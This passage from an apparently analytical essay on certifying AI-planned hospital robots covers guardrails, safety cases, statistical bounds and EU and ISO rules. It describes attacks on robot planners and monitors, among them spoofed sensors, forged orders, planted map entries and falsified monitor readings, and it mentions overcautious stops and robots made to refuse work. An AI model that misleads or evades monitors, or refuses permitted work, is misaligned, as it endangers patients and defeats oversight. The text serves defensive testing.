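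Correct constraints can still fail if the checker receives false data. Suppose a constraint forbids a hospital robot to enter a corridor while a patient is there, and an attacker makes the robot's sensors report that the corridor is empty. A plan to enter the corridor passes the check, and the robot drives towards the patient. Ravichandran and colleagues accept that a badly compromised map would defeat RoboGuard. The hospital could compare the robot's camera data with data from a separate motion sensor in the corridor, so that the attacker would have to falsify both readings.

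Many guardrails use a language model as a judge instead of formal constraints. Liu and colleagues warn that such a judge may have the same weaknesses as the planner if both use the same model, similar prompts or the same false data. RuleGraph's judge doesn't receive the planner's explanation of why its plan is safe, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the verdict. But the planner and the judge both ran on GPT-4o in the main tests, so they could still have shared other weaknesses.

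A judge can miss more attacks when it is given more information. With GPT-4o as the planner, EMBGuard missed 33% of attacks when it received only the instruction and 64% when it also received the camera image. Wang's team suggests that the harmless household objects filling most of the image made the whole request look safe.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) concerns attackers who hijack a robot's mission without making it do anything its safety checks would reject. For example, a forged order might send a hospital robot to the wrong ward. Checking the plan won't stop such an attack, so the hospital also has to test whether the robot verifies who sent an order.

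Proofs are most useful for establishing that a guardrail's software enforces its constraints, and adversarial tests for finding hazards that the constraints miss. In a single hospital, staff could also read the constraints for each corridor and ward before the robot starts work, which would have caught the mistake about the oven.

### Detecting attacks and recovering from them

Detection matters because it can limit the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failed attempt has a probability $d$ of raising an alarm that ends the attack. If the attacker otherwise keeps trying, the probability of eventual success is

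$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}.$$

With $p = 2.5\%$ and no detection, the attacker eventually succeeds. If the hospital detects one failed attempt in ten, the probability falls to about 20%, and if it detects half of them, to about 5%. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that an alarm stops the attacker, for instance by blocking the account that sent the orders, which would not work if the orders were on a poster on the wall.

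False alarms make detection less useful. If a guardrail wrongly flags 3.3% of safe instructions, as RoboGuard did with DeepSeek-V3.2, a hospital with 30 deliveries a day would get about one false alarm daily. If real attacks happened once a month, staff would see around 30 false alarms for each real one and might start to ignore the alarms.

A tester should also measure how quickly a safeguard stops an attack. With GPT-4o, Llama Guard's check of the instruction stopped attacks after 2–6% of the time an unguarded run would have taken. AgentSpec, which checks each action just before the robot performs it, took 51–115% of that time. By then the robot had already carried out part of the plan, so it might stop while holding a hot pan or blocking a doorway.

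An attacker may want to stop the robot. Liu and colleagues describe attacks that make robots freeze or repeatedly refuse to work, and an oversensitive guardrail makes such attacks easier. If the hospital relies on the robot for urgent medicines, testers should count an attack that stops a delivery as successful, even if nobody gets hurt.

Recovery is harder to measure because the damage can outlast the attack. *AuthGuard-R* mentions the EmbodiedGovBench benchmark, which covers recovery and human override, but none of the four RoboGuard evaluations measured whether a robot returned to normal after a successful attack. A hospital could test this by letting a tester plant a false entry in the robot's memory or map and then cutting off the tester's access. The hospital would record how long staff took to find the entry, whether they removed every copy, and how many of the next 100 deliveries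 went wrong. Staff would need tamper-evident logs to find when the false entry appeared. If several robots share a map, the hospital should also count how many of them used the false entry before staff removed it.

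## How are the properties weighed together before a robot is put to use?

After testers have measured all five properties, the hospital must decide whether the robot may start work. This is difficult because improving one property can make another worse, and because an excellent result on one can't make up for a dangerous result on another.

### Where the properties help or hinder one another

Several of the properties support each other. Tamper-evident logs help staff find out when an attacker planted a false entry in the robot's map. A guardrail can check a readable plan before the robot moves, and the plan also helps a nurse decide whether to stop the robot.

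Safeguards can also reduce useful work. In the CAPSafe tests, GPT-5-mini completed fewer tasks safely when it reviewed its own plans for hazards, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed more. The survey *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) reports a concern that overcautious stops lower efficiency in factories.

Extra control points make a robot easier to stop, but they also give attackers more ways in. Suppose each control point has a 1% chance of failing when a nurse needs it, and a 1% chance that an attacker gains access to it in a given year. If these events are independent, the chance that all $n$ control points fail when needed is $0.01^n$, and the chance that an attacker gains access to at least one that year is $1 - 0.99^n$.

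| Control points | None works when needed | Attacker gets into at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 3.9% |

The real gain is smaller, because the ward tablet and the manufacturer's remote link may both fail when the wireless network does. The type of control point also matters, because a button on the robot's body can only stop the robot and only someone next to it can press it, whereas an intruder on the remote link could change the robot's map.

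Monitoring software has the same drawback. In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose a way to supervise robots after release, and warn that an attacker who falsifies the monitor's readings could force a dangerous stop or hide a real problem. They recommend redundant monitors that check each other.

Approval requests lose their value when people stop reading them. Anthropic and Perplexity, two AI companies, have warned the US government about this. Anthropic also found that experienced users of its software agents approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agents more often.

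A hospital can therefore catch more dangerous mistakes by having the robot ask the nurse less often. If the robot makes 30 deliveries a day and asks before each of its six steps, she gets 180 requests. If it asks only before putting down the tray, she gets 30. Suppose that step accounts for 80% of dangerous mistakes, and she reads 90% of the 30 requests and spots every mistake in them. She then catches 72% of all dangerous mistakes. If the robot asked before every step, she would have to read more than 72% of the 180 requests to catch more, which is unlikely on a busy ward.

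Explanations can help attackers as well as staff. In RoboGuard's evaluation, an adaptive attacker who could see the robot's map and safety constraints succeeded about twice as often as one who saw neither. The hospital could show nurses the reason for a detour without giving visitors the full list of constraints.

A planner that varies its plans can keep working when a corridor is blocked, but its behaviour is harder to audit. An auditor can't compare every delivery with one approved plan, and an investigator who repeats the order may get a different route. The evidence for this conflict is mostly indirect. Eide and Holt discuss a related problem in models that keep learning, where the version number no longer identifies how the model behaves. They suggest checking each change against a range of changes that a regulator has approved in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does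 for some medical devices. When routes vary, the hospital can check deliveries against rules instead of plans. For example, a rule that a nurse confirms every handover is equally easy to check whichever corridor the robot took.

### Why a single average misleads

The measures of the five properties come in different units. Feng and colleagues suggest judging controllability partly by how quickly a robot's safety interlocks respond, and recoverability by how often its fallback routines succeed. To average milliseconds with percentages, a tester has to convert them to one scale, and the choice of scale can determine which robot gets the higher overall score. If an instant response scores 100 points and a response of 1,000 milliseconds scores zero, a response of 300 milliseconds scores 70. If the scale runs to 3,000 milliseconds, the same response scores 90.

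Averages can mislead even when every measure is a percentage. The table shows invented results for two versions of the hospital robot.

| Property | What the test measures | Minimum | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Deliveries completed as required | 95% | 99% | 96% |
| Controllability | Stop commands that halt the robot within half a metre | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Explainability | Correct staff predictions after reading an explanation | 75% | 95% | 78% |
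| Auditability | Handovers that the log can check against the rules | 95% | 100% | 96% |
| Attack resistance | Attacks that fail | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Average | | – | 96.4% | 93.0% |

Version A has the higher average score, but it shouldn't be used near patients because it fails to halt in time after one stop command in ten. Its excellent explanations don't make up for the risk of a collision. Version B meets the minimum for every property.

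Giving controllability more weight doesn't solve the problem. If the other four properties share the remaining weight equally, Version B scores higher only when controllability has at least 42% of the total. With that weighting, obeying forged orders would barely lower a robot's score.

An average can also hide a failure within one property. If 2% of Version B's test stops took place on a wet ramp and half of those failed, it would still score 99% overall. Eide and Holt compare a system that averages 0.85 out of 1 but once fell to 0.20 in a particular setting with one that steadily scores 0.60. They argue that an average conceals how different the risks of the two systems are. The hospital should therefore apply its minimum to the wet ramp separately.

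### Problems with minimums

Tests determine whether a robot meets the minimums, but luck affects the results. If a good robot has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 77% chance of passing all five, so its supplier will want to repeat any it failed. But a bad robot with a 5% chance of passing a test has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The hospital should therefore ask for the results of every attempt.

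Eide and Holt would tie a robot's permissions to its worst confirmed result. A bad reading would count only if it recurs or if engineers rule out a measurement error. They point out that keeping the lowest reading without this check would eventually ground every robot, because sensors sometimes give false readings. With a 1% chance of a false reading each day, a robot has a 97% chance of at least one within a year.

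Eide and Holt also have a rule for qualities on which assessors disagree, such as whether a robot preserves a patient's dignity while helping her into a wheelchair. They measure agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For a safety-critical quality, the lower end of the confidence interval must be at least 0.80. Otherwise the score doesn't count towards certification, and a person has to supervise that part of the task. These ideas are sensible, but Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not tested them on real or simulated robots.

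### What a safety case contains

A safety case connects the test results to the decision to put a robot to use. It consists of a claim about a stated use, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the US organisation UL first published in 2020, is built around such a case. It was written mainly for driverless vehicles and doesn't set a pass mark for how safely they must perform.

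Take the claim that the hospital robot will stop before it reaches a person who is walking towards it. The argument is that the robot detects people at a distance $D$, and that the robot and the person together cover less than $D$ before the robot stops:

$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} + w\left(t + \frac{v}{\mu g}\right) < D.$$

Here $v$ is the robot's speed, $t$ its response time, $w$ the person's speed, $\mu$ the friction between wheels and floor, and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms give the distance the robot travels, and the last gives the distance the person walks meanwhile. The evidence comes from tests of the camera, the response time and the brakes.

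Suppose the robot detects people at 1.5 metres and responds in 0.3 seconds, and both it and the person move at one metre per second. On a dry floor with $\mu = 0.5$, they together cover 0.91 metres before the robot stops, so the claim holds. On a freshly mopped floor with $\mu = 0.1$, they would cover 2.13 metres, so the robot hits the person. If the robot slows to half a metre per second on wet floors, the distance falls to 1.09 metres. The safety case therefore has to include that speed limit as a condition, and a way for the robot to determine that the floor is wet.

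Every claim has conditions like this, and a change that breaks one of them voids the claim until someone checks it again.

| Claim | Evidence | Changes that void the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops before it reaches a person | Detection and braking tests at every permitted speed | Heavier loads, worn tyres or a new camera |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 deliveries go wrong | About 3,000 deliveries without a failure | A new model, or a ward with different routes |
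| The log shows whether a nurse confirmed each handover | Comparison with the ward server's records | A new rule that needs a field the robot doesn't record |
| Known attacks rarely succeed | Adaptive attacks by an outside team | A newly published attack or an extra control point |
| Staff can predict the robot's route from its reasons | Prediction tests with nurses | A planner that produces its reasons differently |

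Eide and Holt treat changes in the robot differently from changes around it. If the robot starts to perform worse, they would restrict what it may do. If the hospital turns Ward 3 into a dementia ward, they would certify the robot again for the new conditions, because the old evidence no longer applies even though the robot has not changed. The new test must include every failure that staff have confirmed. Otherwise, a supplier could pass by choosing easier scenarios.

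The main weakness of a safety case is that the supplier usually writes it and has an incentive to look for evidence in the robot's favour. An outside reviewer should look for evidence against each claim, for example by asking what happens when the person is in a wheelchair and the camera system was trained only on images of people standing up.

### Proof or statistical bounds

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, compare two kinds of guarantee. Let $x$ be a scenario, such as one delivery with everything that happens around it, and let $f(x)$ be 1 if the robot is unsafe in that scenario and 0 if it is safe. A deterministic proof shows that $f(x) = 0$ for every possible scenario. A probabilistic guarantee shows that the residual risk, the average of $f(x)$ over the scenarios the robot will meet, is below a threshold $\theta$:

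$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] < \theta.$$

A deterministic proof covers scenarios nobody thought of testing, as long as they fall within its assumptions. It also holds against an attacker who searches for the worst case, whereas a low average risk doesn't, so a proof is the better guarantee where one is possible. For instance, an engineer can prove from the braking formula that a robot with given brakes stops in time at every speed up to a limit.

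He and colleagues argue that such proofs don't scale to robots with large models in busy surroundings. The calculations take too long, or the assumptions have to be so cautious that the robot can barely act. They note that nobody has proved that a driverless car will never crash in real traffic, despite decades of progress. A statistical bound is more feasible, and people can compare it with other risks. For robots that handle objects, they cite a threshold of one failure per 10,000 items.

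They propose using both. Engineers would first identify a set of scenarios in which they can prove the robot safe. For all the others, they would estimate the failure rate $\hat{r}$ in simulation and add upper bounds on three errors:

$$\hat{r} + E_{\text{sample}} + E_{\text{robot}} + E_{\text{surroundings}} < \theta.$$

$E_{\text{sample}}$ is the error from testing a limited number of scenarios. The other two errors come from differences between the simulated and real robot and between the simulated and real surroundings.

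Suppose the hospital requires fewer than 10 dangerous failures in 10,000 deliveries, and the simulated rate is only 2. If the three errors could add as much as 1, 3 and 5, the total is 11 and the robot doesn't meet the requirement. Even unlimited simulation would remove only the sampling error and leave a total of 10, which is still too high. The hospital would need to measure its corridors and how its patients move.

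The method's weak point is that the gaps between simulation and reality are hard to calculate. He and colleagues acknowledge this, and their paper is a roadmap for solving the problem. Their framework also leaves out hacking, so the hospital still needs a separate minimum for attack resistance. Statistics can't determine what the threshold $\theta$ should be, either. For driverless cars, they cite a threshold based on a survey, the crash rate that half the respondents found acceptable.

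### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act covers all five properties in its requirements for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires automatic logs, which support auditability. Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret the system's output, which is part of explainability. Article 14 requires human oversight, including a way to halt the system "in a safe state". Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which cover reliability and attack resistance. None of the four articles specifies how quickly a robot must stop or what share of attacks it must withstand.

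These articles will not apply directly to most robots, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk requirements. Machinery would normally include a delivery robot. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

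The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, already has some requirements that bear on planners. Where relevant, machines with self-evolving behaviour must give operators advance notice of their actions and the reasons for them, and manufacturers must provide for data on safety-related software decisions to be stored for a year. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) noted in August that no harmonised standards for AI existed under the regulation. Until they do, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

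International standards are more specific about hardware. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots, is the standard's first major revision since 2011 and includes explicit requirements for functional safety and cybersecurity, according to OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards*. Functional safety concerns whether protective functions, such as an emergency stop, work when needed. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the new edition sets out these requirements in more detail and aligns them with ISO 13849-1, which grades protective functions by their probability of dangerous failure per hour.

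| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Properties covered | Measurable limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12–15 | High-risk requirements start in December 2027 or August 2028; not directly applicable to machinery | All five | None for performance |
| Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Applies from 20 January 2027; AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 | All five, some only partly | Storage times for certain records |
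| ISO 10218:2025 | Published; industrial robots only | Reliability of protective functions, controllability, attack resistance | Failure rates for protective functions |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition; replacement at final draft in June 2026 | Reliability of protective functions, controllability | Failure rates for protective functions |
| ISO 25785-1, for robots that balance actively | Committee draft in June 2026 | Not final | Not final |

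Each standard covers only certain robots and uses. ISO's draft of the new ISO 13482 covers service robots but excludes industrial and medical applications. According to ISO's summary, the draft for walking and other self-balancing robots applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. If the hospital replaced its wheeled robot with a walking one, the standard for self-balancing robots would not cover it on a ward, even after publication.

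The largest gap is that no rule in the table sets a numerical limit on how often a planner may make a dangerous decision, such as leaving tablets within a confused patient's reach. For comparison, a stop function at level d of ISO 13849-1 must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. One reason for the gap is that there is little consensus on acceptable risk from robots in homes and public places, as Li and colleagues note in *Safety in Embodied AI*.

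China is writing standards for humanoid robots as it increases production. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to complete them by 2028. On 2 December 2026, the industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard that would require every humanoid to have a tamper-proof identifier to help investigators trace responsibility. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that the ministry is consulting on eight more mandatory standards, including ones for electrical and mechanical safety. According to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*, officials expect the country to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026.

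### Certify first, or release in stages?

People who want certification before release argue that patients shouldn't be the ones to discover a robot's faults. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* imagines a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. It criticises the gap before the new machinery requirements take effect, and argues that voluntary standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. Al-Refai and colleagues want graded certification like that used in aviation and car manufacturing.

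The best evidence comes from tests and from use on the road. The DESPITE benchmark found dangerous plans from even the most capable planners without putting anyone at risk. Monitoring after release can be slow to work. For example, reports of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses continued after a recall.

Supporters of staged release reply that no test beforehand can find every fault. Some also argue that strict approval processes are costly and discourage improvements to existing systems. They would set an achievable risk threshold and lower it as the robot improves. The best evidence for their view is that robots have passed their developers' tests and then failed in slightly different conditions, like the walking robot that tripped on a textured carpet. A certificate can also go out of date quickly if the supplier updates the model every month.

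An example shows why both sides are partly right. Suppose a fault endangers a patient in one delivery out of 2,000. A test of 3,000 deliveries has a 78% chance of exposing it, so testing is well worth doing, but it still misses the fault about one time in five. If the test misses it and the hospital starts with two robots making 30 deliveries each per day, the fault occurs about once a month, and staff have time to investigate. If the supplier releases 200 robots at once, each working at the same rate, the fault occurs about three times a day.

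The disagreement is also narrower for some properties than for others. Testers can check the stop function, the logs and the limits on force thoroughly before any patient meets the robot, so there is little reason to leave these checks to a trial on the ward. Finding rare planning mistakes takes more deliveries than a test can include, but a staged release can limit the harm they cause. For example, if a robot makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 deliveries and a porter walking beside it catches nine out of ten of these mistakes, patients are exposed to one in every 10,000 deliveries.

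Staged release works only if the hospital is willing to return a robot to an earlier stage. Eide and Holt would reduce a robot's permissions automatically when monitoring confirms a problem, but require people to review the evidence before extending them. The reduction doesn't have to stop the robot immediately, since one that is lifting a patient should first put her down safely. They also want a clear way back to full service, starting with a period in which a person confirms every consequential action, followed by a supervised trial and an audit. Without a way back, an operator who expects any suspension to be permanent has a reason to hide faults.
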